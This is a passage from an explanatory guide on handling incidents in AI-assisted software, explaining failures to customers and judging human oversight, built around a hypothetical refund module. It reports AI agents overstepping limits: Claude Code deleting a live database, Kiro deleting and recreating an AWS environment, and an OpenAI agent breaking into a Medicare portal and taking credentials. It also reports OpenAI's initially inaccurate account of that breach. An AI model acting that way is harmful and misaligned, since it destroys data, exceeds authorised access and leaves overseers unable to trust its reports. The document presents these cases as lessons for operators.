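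Other components have to be contained in different ways. The shop can replace its fraud model with a simple rule for a day, such as having staff check every refund above £20. The engineer should revoke the payment agent's access to the account, because an instruction to stop works only if the agent follows it. She then has to check for payments already on their way. The payment ledger is the hardest to contain, since the shop can't sell anything while it is off, and an engineer who doesn't understand the ledger can't judge whether halting sales is worse than letting it run.

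### Restoring the service

Rollback is the best argument that an engineer can handle an incident without understanding the component, because the engineer only needs to know which version last worked, how to restore it, and how to tell whether the service is healthy again.

An operator can sometimes recover even when it has no earlier version of its own to restore. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, Nolan (2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted a live system and a database holding years of course data while the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using it to update a website. A setup mistake on a new laptop had led the agent to treat the real system as safe to delete. Grigorev got the data back with help from Amazon's cloud support staff. He later wrote that he had relied on the agent too much and had removed safety checks that should have prevented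 the deletion.

Rollback also fails when nothing in the component has changed. The refund module may have worked for two years until the payment provider became slower to reply. The previous version would then issue refunds twice too, so somebody has to find out why it happens.

### How an average hides the long incidents

Recovery time runs from the start of an incident until the service is back. Suppose that rollback ends 80% of a shop's incidents in 15 minutes. The other 20% need a diagnosis, and take 45 minutes in total if the staff understand the component and 240 minutes if they don't. All these numbers are invented. The mean recovery time is then

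- with understanding: 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 45 = 21 minutes
- without it: 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 240 = 60 minutes.

An hour may sound acceptable, but none of the incidents lasts an hour. Over 100 incidents, the figures look like this:

| | With understanding | Without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Mean recovery time | 21 min | 60 min |
| Median recovery time | 15 min | 15 min |
| Incidents lasting four hours | 0 | 20 |
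| Total downtime | 35 hours | 100 hours |
| Share of downtime from incidents that need a diagnosis | 43% | 80% |

A manager who looks only at the median can't tell the two teams apart. The mean separates them, but only after enough incidents. In a quarter with five incidents, there is a 33% chance that rollback will end all of them, in which case the team that understands nothing will report a mean of 15 minutes.

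Even the 240-minute average may hide a few much longer incidents. If 18 of the 20 long incidents take 100 minutes each and the other two take 25 hours each, the mean is still 240 minutes. A business that can survive a four-hour failure may not survive a 25-hour one.

By the same calculation, if the shop could end 95% of its incidents by rollback, the mean without understanding would fall from 60 minutes to about 26. At a little over 97%, it would match the 21 minutes of the team that understands its components. Increasing the share of incidents that rollback can end would be a sensible way to spend the money for a component like the sales reporting tool. It wouldn't be enough for the ledger, because the remaining incidents would still take four hours each. Cutting rollback time from 15 minutes to 5 would help much less, lowering the mean only from 60 minutes to 52.

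### Diagnosing the cause

Starr and Storey (2026) interviewed 27 professional developers, with 570 years of combined experience, about how they find the causes of unexpected behaviour. *Theory of Troubleshooting* describes the process as building a mental model of the cause. Troubleshooting starts when a system does something the developer's existing model can't explain. The developer thinks of something to try, tries it, and uses the result to narrow down the possibilities. Ruling out a cause also counts as progress. Developers feel stuck when they run out of things to try.

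Understanding the system helps a developer choose what to try first. In one case, after a release failed, a colleague started with the logs, while the developer went straight to the database, which had been troublesome to set up, and saw the problem immediately. If an agent had set up that database, the developer might not have known to look there.

General experience also helps. An engineer who has never seen the refund module may still suspect a repeated request because she has seen duplicate payments elsewhere. But a familiar pattern can also mislead her. One interviewee reported quite often solving the wrong problem because it looked like an earlier one. The interviewees' remedies were to question their assumptions and to change one thing at a time.

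Good records can partly make up for not knowing a component. Another interviewee said that troubleshooting is often simple if developers can see what is happening. Suppose the refund module's log shows the same refund going out twice, ten seconds apart, with no reply from the provider in between. Someone new to the module could suspect the cause within minutes. If the log records only "refund paid", she has to find the cause in the code. In the planted-fault experiment, people who didn't know the code were slow at this.

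People also tire during long diagnoses and get less done in the later hours. Developers interviewed by Starr and Storey described reading code without seeing what it did, and one needed help from a rested colleague. A shop could plan for this by having a second engineer take over after two hours. The first engineer would have to explain the problem, which may itself help. Several interviewees found the answer while explaining a problem aloud, sometimes to a rubber duck.

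These accounts come from memory, and Starr and Storey did not watch anyone troubleshoot. Many participants were senior, and Starr, who did the interviews and most of the analysis, had already written a book on the subject. The theory credibly describes how experienced developers diagnose faults, but it can't be used to estimate how much time an operator saves by understanding the system. Starr and Storey also propose that rising troubleshooting time is an early warning that a team is losing its understanding. This is plausible, and the time is easy to track, but harder faults or worse logs would also increase it.

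### Letting AI find the cause

An AI tool may be able to do much of this work, because it can read thousands of lines of logs while an engineer reads one page. The OpenRCA benchmark tests this on 335 failures from three business systems. A model receives logs and measurements and has to identify details such as which component failed first, when, and why. In the original 2025 paper, the best model solved about 11% of the cases. In February 2026, Anthropic reported about 35% for its model Claude Opus 4.6.

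Anthropic was testing its own product. It has released stronger models since, so the current rate is probably higher. Unlike a coding agent in the shop, a model in the benchmark can't read the code or run an experiment. But every benchmark case has a known answer, while in a real incident the decisive evidence may never have been logged.

An AI tool's wrong diagnosis often sounds as convincing as a right one. The tool may mistake a symptom for the cause, such as blaming a full queue when a slow payment provider filled it. It may rely on outdated documents, as happened at Amazon in 2026. It may also repeat the same wrong account of the system throughout a long exchange, as ChatGPT did with the student who lost an hour in Anderson and colleagues' study. A second AI model can help catch careless reasoning, but it will probably make the same mistake if it reads the same outdated document.

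The engineer can check some diagnoses without understanding the whole component. If the tool's diagnosis is a repeated request, she can block the provider's reply in a copy of the module and check whether the copy sends the request again. Restarting the module and seeing the problem disappear is much weaker evidence, since a restart can hide many different faults.

Competent people tend to agree on the explanation once they have found a bug's cause. Starr and Storey cite an experiment by Böhme and colleagues in which 12 professional engineers diagnosed 27 real bugs and gave essentially the same explanations. An operator can therefore ask a second engineer to check an AI diagnosis and expect a useful answer. But she needs to understand the system well enough to know which test would prove the diagnosis wrong and, on a live payment system, which tests are safe to run.

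The recovery-time example shows what an imperfect tool might be worth. Suppose the tool finds the right cause in 70% of the incidents that need a diagnosis, and that getting its answer, checking it and restoring the service takes 15 minutes. When the tool is wrong, the staff lose those 15 minutes and then do the work themselves.

| | With understanding | Without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Mean for incidents that need a diagnosis, no AI | 45 min | 240 min |
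| The same, with AI | 28.5 min | 87 min |
| Mean for all incidents, with AI | 17.7 min | 29.4 min |
| Longest incidents, with AI | 60 min | 255 min |

On these assumptions, the tool helps the team that doesn't understand the component far more than the team that does, and cuts the gap between their mean recovery times from 39 minutes to about 12. For many components, that would make human understanding hard to justify by recovery time alone. The longest incidents get slightly longer, though, and 6% of all incidents still last more than four hours. The calculation also assumes that staff always recognise a wrong answer from the tool within 15 minutes. A team that doesn't understand the component is more likely to act on a wrong answer, which could start a second incident in a payment system.

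### Repairing the fault

Once the service is running on an old version or with refunds switched off, the repair can usually wait until Monday, when someone who knows the module may be available. Whoever makes the repair has to know what else it affects. An engineer could stop the double refunds by preventing the module from resending requests, but then customers would get no refund when a request failed to reach the provider. A better repair gives each refund a unique number so the provider can ignore repeats. The engineer would think of that only if she knew that an unanswered request may or may not have gone through.

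An agent can write either version, and both might pass the existing tests. David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, told Nolan about AI-written code that looked valid but rested on false assumptions about the company's own system and would have brought down the live database. Nolan also reports a METR study in which human reviewers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that had passed a well-known coding test. Reviewers also reject code for poor quality, so the rejected solutions were not necessarily dangerous.

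The data needs repair as well as the code. Somebody has to list the customers the module paid twice, check the list against the provider's records and decide whether to ask for the money back. The shop can do this without understanding the code, but it needs a reliable record of every payment.

### Learning from it: the dispute over Amazon's outages

After an incident, the operator has to decide what caused it, because that decision determines what the operator changes. Two accounts of the same events can agree on most of the facts and still differ widely, as they did for Amazon's incidents of December 2025 and March 2026.

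In December, a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending failed for 13 hours. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". GeekWire notes that this account came from four people familiar with the matter. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were small but entirely foreseeable, because engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening.

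Amazon blamed user error in the form of misconfigured access controls, and said that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had used a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro requests authorisation by default. The failure affected one service in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage entirely false, and later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

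These accounts can both be true. The agent chose a destructive action and the permissions allowed it, and the two sides disagree about which to call the cause. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which would help in either case.

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app went down for nearly six hours. The Financial Times saw a briefing note for an engineering meeting that described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one of their characteristics. In the same note, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

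CNBC also obtained internal documents. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites CNBC's report that Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. Somebody deleted the reference to generative AI before the meeting. Roytburg credits the Financial Times with discovering this, while Nolan credits CNBC.

Amazon replied that the meeting was routine and the recent outages were unrelated to each other. It said that none involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI, and Fortune (2026) reports that it specifically denied the sign-off rule. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on other internal documents, describes a 90-day "code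 safety reset" in which engineers had to document changes to 335 critical systems and get two reviews. Those requirements could apply to all changes, whether or not AI was involved, so they don't establish whether the sign-off rule existed.

Neither side has published evidence that Amazon's engineers failed to understand code an agent had written. The December incident was mainly a failure to limit what an agent could do. The staff did not realize how broad the role's permissions were, but reading the service's code would not have told them. No one has publicly explained why recovery took 13 hours, and that explanation would be the best evidence of whether a lack of understanding mattered.

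The March incident is closer to the subject because the engineer apparently didn't know enough to recognise bad advice, and the wiki that should have supplied that knowledge was out of date. Someone reading the wiki without AI could have made the same mistake, although they might have noticed the page's age. Engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents, which Amazon disputes. If the engineers are right, the staff who left may have taken some of the missing knowledge with them.

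Amazon has an interest in defending Kiro, which it sells. It told The Register (*Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*) that it had seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but it provided no data that outsiders could check. The newspapers relied on leaked documents and unnamed employees, who may have seen only part of what happened. An operator can fairly cite Amazon's experience as a reason to restrict agents' permissions and keep documents current, but it is weak evidence about cognitive debt.

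### What the wider data can tell an operator

Surveys and telemetry cover many more companies, but most come from businesses with something to sell. DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for its 2025 report. Those who used AI more reported faster but less stable software delivery. Google sells AI coding tools, so the finding about stability runs against its interest and deserves some weight. But the survey can't show that AI caused the instability, because companies that adopt AI quickly may also take more risks in other ways.

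DORA also asks how long recovery generally takes. Both teams in the recovery-time example could truthfully answer "15 minutes", so a question like this may miss the incidents where understanding matters most.

Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, analysed records from more than 10,000 developers in 2025. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, took 91% longer to review them and had 9% more bugs per developer. Because they merged so many more changes, they may have had fewer bugs per change. Faros has a commercial reason to show that companies need better measurement, and the comparison doesn't establish what caused the differences.

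In a 2025 survey of 1,700 people by New Relic, which sells tools for monitoring live systems, respondents whose companies monitored their whole system reported a median cost of $1 million an hour for a serious outage, compared with $2 million for the others. Monitoring may well help staff find faults sooner, but companies that buy complete monitoring probably differ in many other ways, and the costs are respondents' estimates.

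Nolan reports that CodeRabbit examined 470 open-source pull requests and found about 1.7 times as many issues in the AI-written ones as in the rest. However, the figure counts issues found in review rather than incidents, and CodeRabbit sells a tool for finding such issues.

None of these sources measured whether anyone understood the components that failed. For now, an operator will learn more from its own last 20 incidents. For each one, it can record whether rollback worked, how long the diagnosis took, and whether anyone on the call already knew the component.

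### What to prepare

The logs should let a stranger follow what a component did. For each refund, the module could record the refund number, the amount, the time of each attempt, the provider's reply or its absence, and the code version. One of the developers Starr and Storey interviewed recommends adding such clues and better error messages while writing the software. Another had a script that pointed a copy of the code at the environment where a customer had reported a fault. This made it quick to reproduce a problem that might take a whole morning to reproduce elsewhere. The shop should store the logs where its agents can't change them.

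The shop should test rollback before anyone depends on it. It can release a harmless change to the refund module, restore the previous version and time the whole process to see whether it takes 15 minutes or less. It should also restore a backup of the database to a separate machine and check that the records are complete.

Each component also needs a named owner and a deputy. The owner doesn't have to be able to repair everything, but must keep the instructions current, know whom to call, and have the authority to switch the component off. Naming a whole team is less reliable, because at 2 a.m. each member may assume that someone else will answer. For the refund module, the owner could keep a page like this:

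| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How can I tell that it is failing? | Refunds on an order exceed what the customer paid |
| How do I stop it? | Turn off automatic refunds; requests will go to staff |
| What should I avoid? | Restarting it while the provider has requests it hasn't answered |
| Can I roll it back? | Yes, unless the latest version changed the stored data |
| How do I know it is working again? | In the test copy, block the provider's reply and check that only one refund arrives |
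| Who can decide? | The engineer on call can switch it off; the owner or deputy decides when to switch it on |

A rehearsal tests whether the page is right. Someone can cause a fault in a copy of the system and ask an engineer who doesn't own the module to handle it. The shop should time each step separately, because a two-hour total could include 90 minutes to notice the fault or 90 minutes to diagnose it.

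At least one rehearsal in three should use a fault that rollback can't fix, such as a slow payment provider. Otherwise the team will practise only the incidents it already handles well. Once a year, the shop can also leave an outdated page in the documents that its AI tools read. If the engineer follows a tool's advice without testing it, the mistake will do no harm because the rehearsal runs on a copy of the system, and the owner will know which check to add to the page.

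## Explaining a failure to customers

By Monday, the shop's engineers have stopped the double refunds, and somebody has to write to the customers, some of whom have already spent money that the shop now wants back. The customers can't inspect the refund module, so they depend on the shop to tell them what went wrong.

### What customers need to know

A customer needs to know what happened, whether it affected her, why it happened, whether it can happen again and what the shop has changed. The shop can answer some of this from its records, even if nobody on staff understands the module.

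| Question | What the shop needs | If nobody understands the module |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Records of payments and times | The shop can still answer |
| Whom did it affect? | The same records, and an idea of what else the fault could do | The shop finds only the kind of harm it thought to look for |
| Why did it happen? | A diagnosis that somebody has tested | A guess |
| Can it happen again? | The cause and the conditions that trigger it | "We don't know" is the only honest answer |
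| What has changed? | A list of changes, and a test showing that they work | A list, with little reason to think it is enough |

The shop may miss some affected customers if it doesn't know what caused the failure. It can identify the customers it paid twice by comparing refunds with orders. But an engineer who knows that the problem starts when the payment provider doesn't reply will also look for customers whose refunds never arrived, whom a search for duplicates would miss.

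With the fraud model, the shop may not even be able to describe what happened. A wrongly refused refund looks the same in the records as a rightly refused one. Staff would have to recheck a sample of refusals by hand to estimate how many honest customers the model has turned away.

### Two reports of one failure

Suppose the module sent 412 refunds twice. The shop could publish this:

> Some customers may have had a problem with refunds over the weekend. A technical error in one of our AI-assisted systems caused this, and we have now fully resolved it. We take this seriously and apologise for any inconvenience.

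Someone who knew nothing about the failure could have written that report. A customer can't learn from it whether she received too much money or what to do about it. "Fully resolved" is a claim about the cause, but the report doesn't include the cause. The mention of AI doesn't help her work out whether the same thing will happen next month.

A better report would be:

> Between 2:00 and 9:20 a.m. on Saturday, March 14, we sent 412 refunds twice. We have emailed everyone who received one. You don't need to do anything. We will collect the second payment on March 30. If that would leave you short of money, you can reply to the email and we will agree a later date. Our payment provider was slow to reply that night, and our software treated each missing reply as a failed refund and sent the money again. Every refund now has its own number, so the provider can reject a repeat. We blocked the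 provider's replies in 50 tests, and only one refund arrived each time. We took seven hours to notice because we had no alarm for duplicate refunds, and we have now added one.

The shop needs someone who understands the module to write the second paragraph, which makes claims that the provider, an auditor or another engineer could check. The shop can write the first paragraph from good records alone, and many customers will find it more useful than the second.

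OpenAI (2026) published a report like this on its status page to explain why some business customers had lost audit logs, which record activity in their accounts. In November 2025, OpenAI had split a large service into smaller ones and set one of them up incorrectly, which caused it to drop the records. A separate fault disrupted the monitoring, and OpenAI had no alarm for a fall in the number of logs. OpenAI admitted that it had learned of the problem from a customer. The report names the cause and explains why nobody at the company noticed, which customers need to know to judge whether a similar fault could go unnoticed again.

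### Whether an explanation restores trust

Field experiments on apologies have had mixed results. In *The Power of Apology* (2010), Johannes Abeler and colleagues worked with an eBay seller that asked 632 dissatisfied customers to withdraw their poor ratings. About 45% of those who received an apology agreed, compared with about 23% of those offered a small payment instead.

Basil Halperin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, found nearly the opposite among 1.5 million Uber riders whose trips had run late. A late trip reduced a rider's future spending by roughly 5–10%, and an apology did little to restore it unless it came with a coupon. Repeated apologies, and apologies that promised better service, sometimes did worse than no apology. Customers can withdraw a rating without spending any money, so future spending is probably the better measure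 of trust.

An operator that doesn't know the cause of a failure has no good grounds for promising that the failure won't recur. Given the finding about promises, it may lose more by breaking that promise than it gained by making it.

A short explanation can also help. In *How Much Information?* (2016), René Kizilcec studied 103 students in an online course where an algorithm calculated grades by adjusting the marks students gave each other. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they also got a short explanation of the adjustment. Adding the raw marks and the details of the calculation removed that benefit. This is one small experiment on grades, but it suggests that the shop should explain the repeated request in two sentences and leave out the log.

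People sometimes accept an explanation that gives no real reason. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues asked 120 people at a photocopier to let someone else go first. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% agreed to a request with no reason, 94% agreed when the person said they were in a rush, and 93% agreed when the person said only that they had to make copies. For twenty pages, 24% agreed whether they were given no reason or the empty one, and 42% agreed when the person was in a rush. If customers behave similarly, they may accept a vague report after a trivial failure but not when they have something to lose.

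Surveys measure attitudes to AI in general. In 2025, the University of Melbourne and KPMG reported that 46% of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries were willing to trust AI systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* cites an August 2026 survey by JWS Research in which 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk, 17% saw it as an opportunity, and 28% were conflicted. These figures don't show how customers react when AI-written software fails them.

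None of these studies varied how well the operator understood its own system, and no published experiment appears to have done so. The link between understanding and customer trust is therefore an inference. Understanding lets an operator give accurate answers and keep its promises, and both probably matter to customers in the long run.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model's tasks included researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. It was supposed to use published statistics.

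On June 18 (early June 19 in Australia), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password. It retrieved internal files and wrote some of its own. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

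OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old test runs after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. In Australian time, the delay breaks down like this:

| Period | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | 54 days | Apparently nobody, until OpenAI's review |
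| August 12 to September 10 | 29 days | OpenAI |
| September 10 to 19 | 9 days | Services Australia had OpenAI's email, but the prime minister's office didn't know |
| September 19 to 24 | 5 days | The government, but not the public |

August 12 is the date by which OpenAI's security team had documented the incident, so some of its staff may have known earlier.

OpenAI sent its first notice to an inbox where the public reports security weaknesses. Services Australia staff first saw it during a routine check the next afternoon. The agency's security staff took until September 15 to confirm the weakness. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 24 and criticised OpenAI's delay. He also said the investigation would examine why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

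The first accounts were also partly wrong. OpenAI wrote in an email on September 10 that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. In a September 28 statement, which IT-Online reproduces, OpenAI said that the agent had retrieved credentials. The difference matters because an agency that believes its keys are safe has no reason to replace them.

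The government had to revise its account too. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles calling the agents' contact with three other websites "entirely normal". Four days later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used an exposed access key to query a health reporting system in Victoria. OpenAI said it was unclear whether outsiders were meant to have the information the agents found.

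OpenAI apologised for both the breach and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, repeated the apology before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on October 6 and called the response "not good enough". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports his explanation that OpenAI delayed telling those affected because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said the company had learned that it was better to give partial information. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

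By mid-August, OpenAI knew which portal its agent had entered. Services Australia could have used that fact alone to start checking the server and protecting itself. A full account of the agent's behaviour would have helped later.

Waiting can make sense because an early report may be wrong, as OpenAI's email was even after a month, and publishing a weakness before anyone has repaired it can help attackers. But OpenAI could have told the agency privately and made the public announcement after the repair.

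Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now notifies affected organisations before it fully understands an incident, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He said real-time monitoring had let the company report another breach, in New South Wales, within 48 hours. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide and is spending over $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of records for further incidents.

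### The Post Office's Horizon scandal

OpenAI waited because it wanted to know more. In a case that did not involve AI, the British Post Office, a state-owned company, did greater harm over many years by claiming to know things it could not show to be true.

In 1999, the Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office usually required the subpostmaster to make up the difference. It prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting, using Horizon's figures as evidence. Other authorities brought some of the cases, and about 1,000 people were convicted in all.

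Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called the Post Office's helpline 91 times about shortfalls he couldn't explain. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000. He could not afford a lawyer, and in 2007 the High Court found no fault in Horizon and ordered him to pay. The Post Office's legal costs, about £321,000, bankrupted him.

Subpostmasters could see that money was missing from the accounts but had no access to the data that might have shown why. The Post Office depended on Fujitsu for most of its technical knowledge of the system. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and the people best placed to find such evidence worked for Fujitsu and the Post Office.

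In 2013, Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants that the Post Office had hired, reported two defects in Horizon that had affected the accounts of 76 branches. The Post Office continued to defend the system. In 2019, in a case brought by 555 claimants, most of them subpostmasters, Mr Justice Fraser found that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office had denied. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

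A public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. It also found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the older version of Horizon could make errors, yet the company "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

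Ignorance was only part of the Post Office's problem. Some people at the Post Office and Fujitsu knew about faults, and better technical knowledge would not have helped if managers suppressed it. But an operator that can't trace how its system produced a figure has no basis for insisting that the figure is right. Each time a subpostmaster disputed a shortfall, the Post Office could have treated the complaint as possible evidence of a fault and asked Fujitsu to find the transactions behind the shortfall.

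### Duties to explain decisions and report incidents

An operator may owe customers or regulators an explanation by law, although several of the rules written for AI don't apply yet.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, which include some used in hiring, credit and medical devices. A serious incident is one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must report it to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. An operator that bought the system must tell the provider immediately.

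If an operator uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly harms someone, Article 86 gives that person the right to ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The shop's customers probably couldn't use this right against its fraud model, because the Act excludes fraud detection from its high-risk category for credit scoring.

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or, for some systems, to August 2, 2028. Both articles depend on the high-risk category, so they are unlikely to help customers much before those dates.

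The EU's data protection law already imposes some similar requirements. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the procedure had used their personal data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. The same law normally gives an organisation 72 hours to tell the regulator about a personal data breach, and lets it supply the details in stages.

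In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant its specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It isn't enough to say that she failed to reach the required score. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said the requirement applies equally to lenders that use complex algorithms, so a lender can't use a model if doing so prevents it from giving accurate reasons. A 2023 circular added that a lender can't just tick the closest reason on a sample form.

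The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check the current status of both circulars before citing them. The lender must give reasons either way, because the Act and the regulation require it.

A lender doesn't necessarily need to know how a model works inside to meet this duty. The lender can change one item in an application at a time and see which changes would have reversed the refusal. But items such as income and debt often affect the decision in combination, so this method can pick out the wrong reason. Someone has to test the method on cases where the lender already knows the reason for the refusal.

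Australia had no law that required OpenAI to report what its agent did. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that they could choose whether to notify, and both would welcome a legal duty, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. On November 10, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review that followed the breach. It plans to introduce a bill in 2027 and create a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations themselves create no duty and set no start date.

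### What to tell customers before the cause is known

The shop should write to its customers on Saturday morning, although its engineers may not find the cause until Monday. It can do so in four steps.

1. **State the facts.** "Since 2 a.m. today we have sent some refunds twice. We have found 380 so far. We have switched off automatic refunds, so new requests will take up to two days." Customers also need to know what to do: "Please don't send the money back yet."
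2. **Mark what is uncertain.** "We don't yet know the cause. We have checked refunds to bank cards but not to gift cards." A statement that the shop has found no evidence of other problems is worth little unless customers know where it looked.
3. **Set a date.** "We will write again by 5 p.m. on Monday, even if we have nothing new." The shop should choose a time it can meet and then keep to it.
4. **Correct the record.** "On Saturday we said that we had sent 380 refunds twice. The correct number is 412, because our first search left out gift cards." The shop should send this to everyone who got the first message and leave the original online with a note. If it changes the number silently, customers who notice may doubt the rest.

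If another organisation is at risk, the operator should contact someone there with the authority to act, and confirm that they received the message, rather than rely on an email to a public inbox.

The shop may never find the cause, but it can admit this to customers and tell them what it has done to limit the damage: "We have not found out why this happened, and it could happen again. We now stop automatic refunds when they reach £2,000 in a day, and an alarm goes off if we pay anyone twice." Many customers would probably accept that explanation for a problem with a £30 refund.

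The shop would need to know more before accusing someone. Suppose its records show two refunds to a customer who says only one arrived. The shop should not take her money or report her for fraud until it can trace the second payment to her account.

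## Judging whether oversight is competent

Since the double refunds, the shop has required a person to approve every payment its AI agent proposes. The shop can truthfully tell a bank or an insurer that a human checks everything, but that means little unless the person can recognise a wrong payment and stop it.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and that a person can do this only if she meets four conditions:

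- **Causal power:** she can change what the system does, or undo its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it.
- **Self-control:** she can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can prevent this, and so can work so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests their proper weight.

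A stop button that halts a whole production line gives an overseer causal power, even if she would hate to press it, but a button that isn't connected to anything does not. The shop's "reject" button would be nearly useless if the agent could keep proposing the same payment until somebody approved it.

The conditions are close to a truism, since someone who can prevent a harm, knows how, wants to and stays attentive will usually prevent it. They are more useful for finding out why oversight fails. For example, a reviewer may let wrong payments through because she has no power to stop them or because she can't tell which ones are wrong. More training can help only with the second problem, which a better stop button wouldn't fix.

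Some measures help with one condition but harm another. If a reviewer has to justify her decisions, she may pay closer attention. But if she has to file a report only when she overrules the system, she may let doubtful cases through to avoid writing one. A reliable system also gives her good reason to focus on other things, and after months without a problem she may stop checking it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops about designing oversight jobs, recommends giving overseers stimulating work and some autonomy.

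### Accepting responsibility without understanding

Sterz and colleagues hold that someone is morally responsible for an outcome only if she meets the first three conditions. On this view, a reviewer who approves code she can't understand isn't morally responsible when it fails, even if she is blamed for it.

Some practitioners think of cognitive debt in much the same way. In a focus group by van Heesch and colleagues, summarised by Oertel and colleagues, 22 participants described it as an organisational risk in which people accept responsibility for parts of a system they don't fully understand. The participants distinguished this from losing skills. An excellent engineer can still be answerable for a module she has never read. A focus group can't show how common this is, but it suggests that anyone who approves AI-written code should be asked what they are accepting responsibility for.

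People may also feel less responsible when their approval is a formality. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. A reviewer who feels her decision makes no difference has little reason to investigate a suspicious payment.

### The case against relying on overseers

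Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that most evidence shows people can't do what these policies ask of them. The policies therefore make flawed systems look safe and shift blame from the leaders who chose a system to the staff who use it.

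In one of his cases, police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the officers' investigation, and the detective and his commanding officer were disciplined. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but they hadn't chosen to buy the system.

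Overseers can also add errors. Suppose the shop's fraud model judges 1,000 refund requests and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer corrects half of those, but she also overturns 2% of the 980 correct decisions, which is about 20. That leaves 30 errors instead of 20. At this error rate, she reduces the total only if she overturns fewer than about 1% of the correct decisions. She may still be worth having if the errors she catches cost much more than the ones she adds.

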